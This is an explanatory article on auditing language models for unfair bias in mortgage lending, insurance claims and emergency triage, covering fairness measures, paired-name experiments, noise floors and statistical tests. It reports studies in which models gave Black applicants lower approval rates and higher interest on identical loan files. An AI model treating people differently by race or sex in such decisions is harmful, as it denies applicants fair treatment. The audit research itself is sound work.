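# Auditing language model decisions in lending, insurance and clinical triage for unfair bias

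## How language models take part in these decisions, and what unfair means

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to reply to the text it receives. Lenders, insurers and hospitals have begun using or testing these models in work that leads to decisions about people, such as whether an applicant gets a mortgage, how much an insurer pays for a damaged car, or how soon a doctor sees a patient. The law restricts different treatment in these decisions based on protected attributes such as race, sex or religion. An auditor looking for unfair bias tries to find out whether a model's decisions depend on a protected attribute, or burden one group more than another, without a good enough reason.

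An auditor can send the model cases and study its answers, or study the computation inside the model that produced them. Outsiders can seldom study the computation, and often the company that uses the model can't either, so it matters a great deal whether studying the answers is enough. What the auditor should look for depends on the model's task and on what "unfair" means for that task.

### A mortgage, a damaged car and a patient

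A model may summarise a file for a person to read, score the file, recommend an outcome, or decide the case with nobody checking. The same model can do any of these, sometimes several in a row.

When someone applies for a mortgage, a language model may extract their income and debts from pay slips and bank statements. Underwriting software may then score the file, and a human underwriter may confirm or overrule the result. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had language models recommend decisions. Their prompt gave the applicant's income, the loan amount, the ratio of debts to income, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, the purpose and type of the loan, and two facts about the neighbourhood, which were its income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population. The model had to answer "approve" or "deny" and, for a denial,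 choose its reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report to the government, such as credit history or insufficient cash. Applicants learn from these codes what to fix before applying again. No underwriter reviewed the answers, because this was an experiment on old records.

A vehicle claim starts with a photograph of the damage, data about the vehicle and usually the driver's account of what happened. *Beyond the Binary*, by Huang, Shamim and colleagues, describes a simulation in which a model used this material to judge whether the claim was eligible, how severe the damage was, and how much to pay. In an ordinary claims office, an adjuster would make those judgements or at least approve them.

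In an emergency department a nurse or doctor hears the patient's complaint, measures pulse and breathing, and assigns an urgency level. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that also takes account of the tests and treatment the patient will probably need. A language model can enter at several points:

- While the nurse is still talking to the patient. Sun, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Workflow Efficiency via Speech Recognition and RAG*, propose a system that turns the conversation into text, looks up the relevant triage guideline and passes both to a language model on the hospital's own computers.
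- In place of the nurse's judgement, at least on paper. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models 39,375 past cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki and had each return an urgency level, a clinic and a yes or no on admission. They concluded that the models suit supervised support and should not work alone.
- After the nurse has decided. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* envisages the model as a second reader in the background, which flags doubtful ratings for a senior colleague.

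Software can also sort patients before they reach a hospital. A new tool in the NHS App, the patient app of England's health service, asks patients questions that adapt to their answers. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a route on which the tool writes a summary and a clinician reviews it before the patient hears about next steps. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes another route, on which the tool directs the patient to a service such as a pharmacy or A&E, or to self-care advice. Apparently no clinician needs to see the case first. If so, the software is making the decision. The most worrying error there is undertriage, rating a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants.

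Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it appears if the reviewer reads only what the model wrote. For example, a model's summary of a woman's chest pain might keep the word "anxious" but omit the pain in her arm. The clinician would then make the decision from a biased summary, and an audit that covers only final decisions would blame the clinician for the model's error.

### Actual use in 2026

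The most reliable figures are for insurance. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, which includes language models, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA classes 64% of the reported uses as back-office tools, such as those for extracting data from invoices and medical reports, drafting emails or assisting underwriters. The other 36% face customers, mostly as chatbots and voicebots. *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, by the lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026), reports that about another 23% of insurers plan to start within three years, but few want to deploy autonomous agents. The two-thirds figure covers any use of generative AI, so it doesn't show how many insurers let a model settle claims. Back-office uses can still affect decisions, because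 an error in extracting figures from a medical report can carry through to the decision.

It is less clear how much lenders use language models. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of 38% for AI adoption among mortgage lenders in 2024, with 63% of adopters relying on outside suppliers for tasks that include underwriting and risk scoring. That figure covers AI of every kind, and much of it may be older software. In October 2025, *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption* (Ivey, 2025) reported that AI had become normal in the industry but that many lenders hesitated to rely on it for making new loans. Two years earlier, the lenders in Fannie Mae's *Artificial Intelligence and Mortgage Lending* (2023) had mostly recommended AI for compliance, checking underwriting data and appraisal. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, have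 since set rules for lenders' use of AI. In July 2026, Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) addressed lenders that finance apartment buildings as well. These rules suggest that the companies expect wide use, but they don't show how many loans language models have approved or refused.

In emergency medicine, language models are studied far more than they are used. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers on language technology for emergency departments. Five dealt with triage, one collected its data alongside live care, and none reported clinical deployment in an emergency department's workflow. Most tests of triage used notes completed later in the visit, which contain more than a nurse knows when the patient arrives, so the results overstate how well the model would perform at that point.

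Some hospitals have gone beyond that literature and put language models into use. ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reported in July that a system named Shaked had been running for six months in the emergency departments of Rambam hospital in Haifa, where it suggests diagnoses and treatments. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) confirms that Shaked combines several language models, and found that it fitted safely into the department's work but that clinicians used it less and less over the four-week pilot. Shaked is an example of live use in emergency care rather than of live triage, because suggesting a diagnosis is different from deciding the order in which patients are seen.

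Other tools do sort patients, but it is less clear whether they are language models. NHS England expects the NHS App's triage tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user by April 2028, but doesn't say whether it is a language model. According to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026), the evidence so far is one trial at a Sussex practice, where phone queues fell by 29%, and that figure had not been independently published as of July. At the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, an AI voice agent on the nurse triage line is moving from a pilot to all eight sites. The pilot cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, Hughes (2026) reported in December in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi,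 2026) summarises a study in which nurses with an AI triage aid identified critically ill patients more accurately. This is good evidence for AI triage, but not necessarily for language models.

Queue lengths and call volumes do not measure fairness. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and found that the equity results were projected from assumptions rather than observed in patients.

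### How a language model differs from a scorecard

A conventional credit score comes from a formula that weights a fixed list of inputs and adds them up. The lender approves applicants who score above a cut-off. An auditor who has the formula can check whether sex is an input and how much each permitted input counts. The same file always gets the same score unless someone changes the formula.

A language model takes free text rather than a fixed list of inputs. That text might include a driver's story, a nurse's note, a name or a turn of phrase, and any of these can carry information about a protected attribute even where no field records it. A permitted input that carries such information, such as a neighbourhood or a college, is called a proxy. The mortgage prompt of Agarwal and colleagues never mentions the applicant's race, but it gives the minority share of the neighbourhood, which a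 model can treat as a stand-in for race.

A model's answer also depends on the prompt, which includes the instructions and the layout of the case as well as its facts. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared models with nurses on 16,107 real visits to a German emergency department. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and reached the top of that range only when the prompt led the model through the triage rules step by step. The wording of the prompt appeared to matter more than the choice of model. Prompts can also shift bias. When Huang and colleagues removed the claimant's name, one model, GPT-4o, went from favouring one gender category to favouring another. An audit therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and a company that rewrites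 the prompt has changed what the auditor tested.

Chance can also affect a decision. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it commonly draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on an identical file can end in different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most likely fragment, but a deployed system may not work that way. Benning and colleagues found substantial variation between runs in 23% of cases. An auditor has to measure this baseline variation, called the noise floor, before attributing a changed decision to a changed name.

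Suppliers replace their models, sometimes without changing the name customers use to access them. Huang and colleagues found seven statistically significant gender disparities in GPT-4o and one in its successor, GPT-5. Another update could just as easily make disparities worse, and they recommend a new audit whenever the version changes. EIOPA found that insurers rely heavily on outside suppliers, so an insurer may not always know when a model has changed.

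### Six meanings of unfair

Two of the meanings come from discrimination law. Disparate treatment is deciding a case differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender refuses a woman a loan it would have given a man with the same file. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more without sufficient justification. For example, a lender that makes no loans below $100,000 shuts out buyers in cheap neighbourhoods. If most of those buyers are Black and the lender has no good business reason for the threshold, the rule can be challenged whatever the lender intended. Laws differ in which of the two they forbid and where they apply.

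An auditor can calculate the other four. Here $A$ is the applicant's group, $\hat{Y}=1$ means an approval, $Y=1$ means that the applicant repays the loan (or would repay it), and $S$ is the model's score.

- The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, $P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=b)$. If a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants, the gap is 10 percentage points.
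- Equal error rates means that the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group, so that $P(\hat{Y}=0\mid Y=1,A)$ and $P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=0,A)$ don't depend on $A$. Of the applicants who would have repaid, the lender wrongly refuses 5% of the men and 5% of the women, and its rates of wrong approvals match as well.
- Calibration means that cases with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group: $P(Y=1\mid S=s,A)$ doesn't depend on $A$. Among applicants with a score of 90, nine in ten repay, whichever group they belong to.
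- Invariance to a changed group signal means that the decision stays the same when the auditor changes only the signal. The lender approves the file under the name Emily and also under the name Lakisha.

These measures are distinct, and a lender generally can't satisfy all of them when groups repay at different rates. They also require different evidence. Calculating the parity gap requires only decisions and group membership. Federal mortgage records quoted by Agarwal and colleagues show that in 2023 US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, a gap of 10.8 points. We can't tell from this gap alone how much is due to prejudice and how much to differences in income or debt. Some disparity remains after researchers allow for those differences, which is why the records still worry people. Measuring error rates and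 calibration requires outcomes, and there is no repayment record for refused applicants. Testing invariance doesn't require outcomes, only the ability to put the same question to the model twice.

### When a difference is justified

A good decision should sometimes change with the attribute, so invariance is not as clean a test as it looks. Lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman, but not in a man of the same age, raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill within hours. Fever is an emergency in a two-week-old baby but usually not in a healthy adult. A triage model that ignored sex and age would be dangerous. By contrast, a change in ethnicity alone, with the same symptoms and vital signs, would rarely justify a lower rating. Nedos and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic patients often receive less urgent ratings than white patients, but their own study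 couldn't test for this because the Greek hospital kept no record of ethnicity.

Insurers have their own justification for treating groups differently, because premiums follow risk. Where the law lets insurers price by sex, young men can pay more for car insurance because as a group they crash more. Huang and colleagues list bans on pricing car insurance by gender in California, Michigan and the European Union, and cite a 2026 comparison in which men paid more than women in 38 US states. In claims, however, risk can't justify a model that pays men and women different amounts for the same dent, because the repair cost doesn't depend on the driver's sex. An attribute can therefore be lawful to use in pricing a policy but unfair to use in paying a claim, so an auditor has to settle which stage is under test before counting any differences.

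### Output-only and internal access

An auditor with output-only (black-box) access can send inputs to the model and read its answers but cannot see inside it. An auditor with internal (white-box) access can also read or alter the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output.

An auditor can prove from outputs alone that a model treats names differently, by showing that its decisions change more often than the noise floor allows when only the applicant's name is changed. Proving that no problem exists is much harder. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 real claims at random, changes the claimant's sex in each, and sees no decision change. The flip rate, which is the share of such pairs in which the decision changes, could still be as high as about 0.1% (the usual 95% bound is roughly three divided by the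 number of pairs). Huang and colleagues put a mid-size US car insurer's volume at more than 165,000 claims a year, so a flip rate of 0.1% would mean about 165 changed decisions a year. The bound applies only to the signal the auditor varied and to the prompt and model version tested.

Access to a model's internals could in principle close some of that gap. An auditor might find activations that track an applicant's race, alter them, and see whether the decision changes, which could expose a proxy nobody had thought to test. But a model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. A finding of disparate impact also depends on who applies for loans and whether the lender has a good business reason for its rule, and the weights contain no information about either.

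The supplier often decides whether an auditor can look inside a model. Huang and colleagues could reach their six commercial models only through the providers' interfaces, so they had to infer everything from the models' answers. Agarwal and colleagues ran four open models on their own university's computers and could have looked inside them, but still based their audit on outputs. An insurer that buys its model off the shelf will usually have the same limited access as Huang and colleagues. Mitton and Smith advise such firms to log their prompts and compare inputs with outputs.

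## How a paired-case experiment is built and analysed

In a paired-case experiment, an auditor submits the same case twice, changing only a group signal such as the name, to test whether the decision stays the same. Social scientists developed the method to study discrimination by people, and most of what they learned about its weaknesses also applies when testing models.

### From employers to models

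The method goes back to the civil rights movement, when pairs of testers, matched as closely as possible except for race, applied for the same job or home. But no two people are identical, and the testers knew the study's purpose, which could change how they behaved. Written applications avoid both problems, and researchers in Britain were already using them around 1970.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Most employers received four résumés, two randomly given white-sounding names such as Emily Walsh and two given Black-sounding names such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those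 with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications couldn't explain the gap.

The four résumés sent to an employer had to differ, since anyone who saw the same résumé under two names would get suspicious. A model that handles each case in a fresh session has no record of the previous one, so an auditor can send it the same file under two names. An auditor can also repeat a question far more often than an employer would tolerate. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) put 42 prompts to a model under 40 names, 100 times each, and collected 168,000 answers.

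### Building the pairs

1. Choose the base cases. Real files are best, because they resemble what the model will see in use. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. Borderline cases reveal the most, since a model will probably refuse an applicant with no income under any name. But a sample made up only of borderline cases overstates how often decisions change in everyday use.
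2. Choose the signal. It can be a name, an explicit statement ("the applicant is a Black woman") or a proxy such as a dialect or a college.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including the instructions and the answer format. This is harder than it sounds. Gaebler and colleagues changed pronouns and titles along with names, removed mentions of husbands and wives, and gave every applicant a degree from one of three similar universities, because a historically Black college would have contradicted a white-sounding name.
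4. Repeat the runs. The auditor sends each version several times and mixes up the order, so that a change in the supplier's service doesn't fall on one version only.
5. Compare the two answers within each pair, and record which version did worse as well as whether the answers differ.

A mistake at the third step can look like bias. In a small pilot reported in *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found two results that seemed to show a model treating some patients differently. But the model had declined one request, and the reissued version contained extra wording that the comparison versions lacked, so they discarded both results.

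Even a perfect name swap tests only the effect of the name, so a model could pass every such test and still penalise applicants for other details that act as proxies for race or gender. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and colleges from the real applications, the differences in the model's ratings between groups barely changed, and a simple statistical classifier could still predict race and gender from what was left.

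### What a name signals

Bertrand and Mullainathan took their names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing those much more common in one racial group than the other. They asked 30 people in Chicago which race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black by frequency but which many people don't perceive that way.

Names also suggest social class. To see whether employers were reacting to class rather than race, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks with the average education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relationship. This suggests that class didn't explain employers' reactions in 2001, but it may still affect a language model's decisions. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names they used to test models. The volunteers identified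 the intended race every time. They also judged the Black names to be lower-status in 56% of ratings and the white names in none, and found the Black names less familiar (3.0 against 3.95 out of 5). In 95% of ratings of the Hispanic names, they assumed the person was born abroad.

If a model scores Lakisha lower than Emily, it may be responding to race, perceived class, unfamiliarity or some mixture. Using several names per group guards against the quirks of one name, but the auditor must also match the names on perceived class to separate race from class. Salinas and colleagues conclude that a name audit measures the effect of names, and therefore bears on disparate impact rather than disparate treatment, though they note that some legal scholars disagree. The distinction matters less for a loan decision, because an applicant's name is no reason to refuse a loan, whatever the name suggests.

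A model may also fail to pick up the signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race in four ways. It also asked the models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-5.2 recognised Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names. Gaebler and colleagues had mostly found agreement above 90%, probably because they changed more than the first name and asked for a race outright.

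The choice of signal for race often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions. An audit that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about a third of the time. The signal that disagreed was usually dialect or conversation history, and rarely a name. The tests used requests for advice rather than decisions about applicants, but an auditor would still do well to use several signals and report each separately.

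### Counting the changes

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 loan applications to a model under two names, A and B, and gets these results:

| | Approved as B | Denied as B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as A | 740 | 30 |
| Denied as A | 60 | 170 |

The model denies 23% of applications under name A and 20% under name B, a gap of 3 percentage points. The flip rate is 9%, because the decision changes with the name for 90 of the 1,000 applications.

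The other 910 pairs don't help to show which name does worse. If the name made no difference, each of the 90 changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the auditor would expect about 45 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With $b$ pairs denied only as A and $c$ denied only as B, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-30)^2}{90}=10.$$

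A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more only about 0.16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points. If the auditor had treated the answers as coming from two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants, the equivalent statistic would have been only 2.7, and the audit would have missed the difference.

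The same calculation applies to human decisions. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 111 employers favoured the applicants with white-sounding names and 46 favoured those with Black-sounding names, which gives a statistic of about 27.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If an auditor makes 1,000 pairs by putting 20 pairs of names on each of 50 files, the pairs from one file will tend to give similar results, and the test will overstate the strength of the evidence. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every application, so they calculated their margins of error with the original application as the unit.

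### How many pairs an audit needs

Now suppose the true gap is 2 points, with denial rates of 22% and 20%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level with one run per version. For pairs, the number needed depends on the gap $d$ and the flip rate $f$:

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{f}+0.84\sqrt{f-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

| Design | Sample needed | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, flip rate 9% | about 1,760 pairs | 3,500 |
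| Pairs, flip rate 20% | about 3,900 pairs | 7,800 |
| Two independent groups | about 6,500 per group | 13,000 |

Paired designs need a smaller sample because most of the variation in lending decisions comes from differences between applications, which pairing cancels out. This advantage shrinks as the flip rate rises and disappears at about 33%, the flip rate these denial rates would give if the two answers in a pair were independent.

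The auditor needs to know the flip rate before running the audit, but a small pilot can supply a rough figure. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) warn in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* that power calculations are not straightforward for matched yes-or-no outcomes.

### The noise floor

If a model denies an application with probability $p$, two identical runs will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The noise floor is the average of this probability over all cases, and an auditor estimates it by sending each input to the model repeatedly.

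Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with 16 invented patients and six yes-or-no clinical decisions, usually running each case ten times. Their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave conflicting answers in 8.7% of comparisons. The figure was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor supplier predicted it. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) repeated an audit with the batches reshuffled and found a much lower floor, with only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions changing. Floors vary too much for an auditor to rely on one measured on a different model or task.

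It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this goes wrong. Suppose a model denies an application with probability 0.3 under name A and 0.2 under name B. Repeated runs disagree 42% of the time under A and 32% under B, an average of 37%. The chance that an A run and a B run disagree is

$$0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38.$$

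A 10-point difference in the chance of denial adds only one point to the flip rate, because the increase is the square of the difference ($0.1^2=0.01$). A flip rate barely above the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness.

The direction of the changes is much more informative than the flip rate. If the noise floor in the example with 1,000 pairs were 8.7%, nearly all of the 9% flip rate would be noise. The 60 to 30 split would still be strong evidence that the name affected decisions, because noise alone is equally likely to favour either name. However, McNemar's test can miss effects that cancel out, as can happen if a model penalises women who apply for business loans and men who apply for home loans. To find these effects, the auditor has to test the two kinds of loan separately, or repeat each version of a case enough times to estimate its chance of denial.

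Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next fragment of text, can reduce the noise. At zero, the software always picks the most likely fragment. A temperature of zero removed the noise completely for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed through a supplier still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. Zero is also the wrong setting if the deployed system uses a different temperature. A name that raises the chance of denial from 49% to 51% could flip the decision every time at temperature zero, but would add only two denials per hundred decisions in the deployed system.

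Repeating identical inputs doesn't show how a model reacts to harmless edits, so some auditors add a control for this. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, swapped names within a group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If Keisha and Aaliyah get different answers as often as Keisha and Emily do, the model is probably sensitive to names in general rather than to race. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) made 20 random word substitutions in each case and checked whether changing the group signal flipped more decisions than the substitutions did.

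### Many tests and planted disparities

Audits usually cover several models, groups and prompts, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 34 independent tests at the 5% level and no bias anywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 83%. Auditors commonly address this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor ranks the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme if there were no bias) from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor then counts that result and all those ranked before it as findings. On average, no more than about 5% of findings should be false alarms.

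The opposite danger is a test that can't detect anything. To check for this, an auditor can plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis finds it. Morla and colleagues built a fake model that scores applicants out of 100 and subtracts 25 points from every applicant with a Black woman's name. Their software has to flag this disparity, and it also has to report a disparity of exactly zero for a fake model that ignores names.

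A penalty of 25 points is so large that this check catches broken software but not a weak design. A stricter check is to plant the smallest disparity that would matter. In the 1,000-pair audit, the auditor could take answers with no real gap and a noise floor of 7%, change 2% of them from approval to denial under name A, and run the test again. Over many repetitions, the test would detect the planted gap only a little more than half the time. A finding of no bias from that audit would therefore be weak evidence against a gap of 2 points.

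### AgentFairBench

AgentFairBench puts most of these ideas into practice and corrects an error that its own authors had made. (Two of them, Bellibatlu and Singh, also worked on *Instability Floors*.) Its 48 invented profiles describe 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. None contains a pronoun, an age or a place. Each profile appears under six names, one for each combination of white, Black or Hispanic with male or female. The model gives a yes-or-no decision and a score in response to each of up to five prompts, which range from "decide directly" to a simulated panel discussion. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

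In an early draft, they subtracted the lowest of each profile's six scores from the highest and divided this range by the typical difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as substantial bias. But six scores usually span a wider range than two, even when all the variation is noise, just as the tallest and shortest of six strangers usually differ more in height than two strangers do.

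They then proved how large the inflation is. Let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be independent scores from the same distribution, with $F(x)$ the probability that a score is at most $x$. The highest score exceeds $x$ with probability $1-F(x)^k$, and the lowest does so with probability $(1-F(x))^k$. Subtracting the second from the first and adding up over all $x$ gives the expected range:

$$E[R_k]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-F(x)^k-(1-F(x))^k\right]dx.$$

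For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is $2.534\sigma$ for six scores and $1.128\sigma$ for two. The ratio is about 2.25 even without bias, so the early result of 2.4 was almost entirely an artefact. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model randomly denies each application with 10% probability, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but a set of six contains at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

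The correct comparison is between the range of scores across six names and the range across six runs that differ only by noise. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 appeared to have a name range larger than the noise under the faulty comparison, and 10 did under the correct one. Most of those 10 came from Llama, whose scores vary so little between runs that the ratio of name range to noise range becomes unreliable.

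Morla and colleagues also tested whether the same group consistently scored lower. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the group averages were as far apart as the real ones. After correction for 34 tests, four combinations showed a consistent difference. All four were in hiring, two from Sonnet and one each from Fable and Llama. White men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. These gaps are well below the variation between identical runs, but they recur across enough profiles to affect the averages. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50% of the white men and 65% of the Black women.

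The direction of the difference is less certain than its existence. The test doesn't identify which group stands out, and with five names per group it can't separate a group effect from the effect of particular names. Still, the result fits Gaebler and colleagues' finding that eight older models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher for teaching jobs. Salinas and colleagues found the reverse in advice about matters such as buying a car or setting a salary, where Black women's names got the worst outcomes. The direction of bias apparently varies with the task and the model, so a result from hiring is weak evidence about lending.

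For loans and triage, AgentFairBench found no consistent difference between groups on either of the models tested. With 12 profiles and three runs each, the design had a 92% chance of detecting a shift in one group's scores of 0.8 times the run-to-run standard deviation, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. An underwriter rated the loan profiles only 2.9 out of 5 for whether they contained enough information to decide, and a clinician reviewing the triage profiles objected that triage ranks patients rather than accepting or rejecting them. The results are therefore evidence against a large bias on such simple cases, but not against a moderate one. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each, which would detect the smaller shift about 97% of the time. This would cost little, since a run of 1,080 calls on Haiku cost about $2.20.

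## Experiments on lending and insurance decisions

AgentFairBench had only 12 loan profiles. Two much larger experiments used real mortgage records, and in both, most language models gave worse outcomes to otherwise identical applications when the prompt indicated a Black borrower or a minority neighbourhood. But the models in those experiments were old or small. The evidence on insurance covers some newer models, but there is less of it, and it mostly concerns gender rather than race.

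### Race stated in the application

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, drew 1,000 applications for ordinary 30-year home loans from the records that US lenders filed for 2022. The public records leave out credit scores, so they made six versions of each application, combining a score of 640 (fair), 715 (about average) or 790 (very good) with a label identifying the applicant as Black or white. They asked the model to approve or deny each of the 6,000 versions and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%. The main test, in April 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, at temperature zero. Bowen and colleagues revised the paper in August 2025 and kept the same main figures in their slides for a January 2026 conference.

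They estimated the effect of race with a regression:

$$y_{i,m}=\beta_{CS}\,\text{CreditScore}_{i,m}+\beta_B\,\text{Black}_{i,m}+\phi_i+u_{i,m}.$$

Here $y_{i,m}$ is the model's decision (or interest rate) for version $m$ of loan $i$, and $u_{i,m}$ is the error. The term $\phi_i$ captures everything that the six versions of a loan share, such as income and property value, so $\beta_B$ is the average difference between the Black and white versions of the same loan. This equals the gap in a paired-case experiment.

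GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of the versions labelled white and 87% of those labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also proposed interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Bowen and colleagues compared these gaps with the effect of credit scores. Raising the score by 61 points increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so labelling an applicant Black reduced approvals as much as lowering the score by about 120 points. That figure is large partly because credit scores had little effect on this model's approvals. Scores affected interest rates much more, and there the label had the same effect as lowering the score by about 30 points.

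The gaps were widest for weak applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap grew to 13.3 points and the interest gap to 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, the extra interest comes to about $35,700 over 30 years. Applicants with high debts relative to income also faced a larger approval penalty, roughly 15 points. Some of this pattern is mechanical, because a model that approves nearly every strong application can't show a large approval gap among strong applicants. But interest rates have no such limit, and the interest gap also widened for weaker applicants.

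Bowen and colleagues also compared each label with a prompt that didn't mention race. Hispanic applicants did somewhat worse than applicants with no label, with approval rates 1.2 points lower and interest rates 0.12 points higher, while white applicants did slightly better. In separate tests, 70-year-olds had approval rates 1.6 points lower than 30-year-olds and interest rates 0.17 points higher. Results for men and women did not differ significantly.

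Bowen and colleagues tested whether higher risk could justify the higher interest rates by matching 1,000 approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, which contain real credit scores and show who later fell behind on payments. When the prompt left race out, the model's rates were 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers, and credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios explained nearly all of that gap. When the prompt included the borrower's true race, a gap of 0.43 points remained after the same adjustment. Black and white borrowers fell behind about as often, so Bowen and colleagues argue that the extra interest doesn't reflect risk.

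The payment comparison is imprecise, however. About 10% of borrowers fell behind, and the 95% interval for the difference in that rate runs from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher for Black borrowers. The adjusted gap is better evidence of bias because it appeared only when the prompt included race, even though the loans were the same. This is disparate treatment, and access to the model's outputs alone was enough to prove it. The result also suggests that leaving race out of the prompt would have prevented the adjusted gap for this model, at least when the file contains only numbers and the name of a state.

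In another test, Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. They also tested the effect of naming a city, using the cities with the largest and smallest Black population shares in each state. Interest rates were 0.06 points higher for the city with the larger share, but approval rates did not differ significantly. A city is a weak signal of race in much of the country. In Georgia the two cities were 92% and 10% Black, but in Montana they were 1.2% and 0.6%, so the national average probably understates the effect where cities differ sharply.

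### Eight models from 2023 and 2024

Bowen and colleagues repeated the stated-race test on seven other models. The last column shows how much more interest, in percentage points, each model proposed for Black applicants.

| Model | White approved | Black approved | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 0.09 |
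| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 0.19 |
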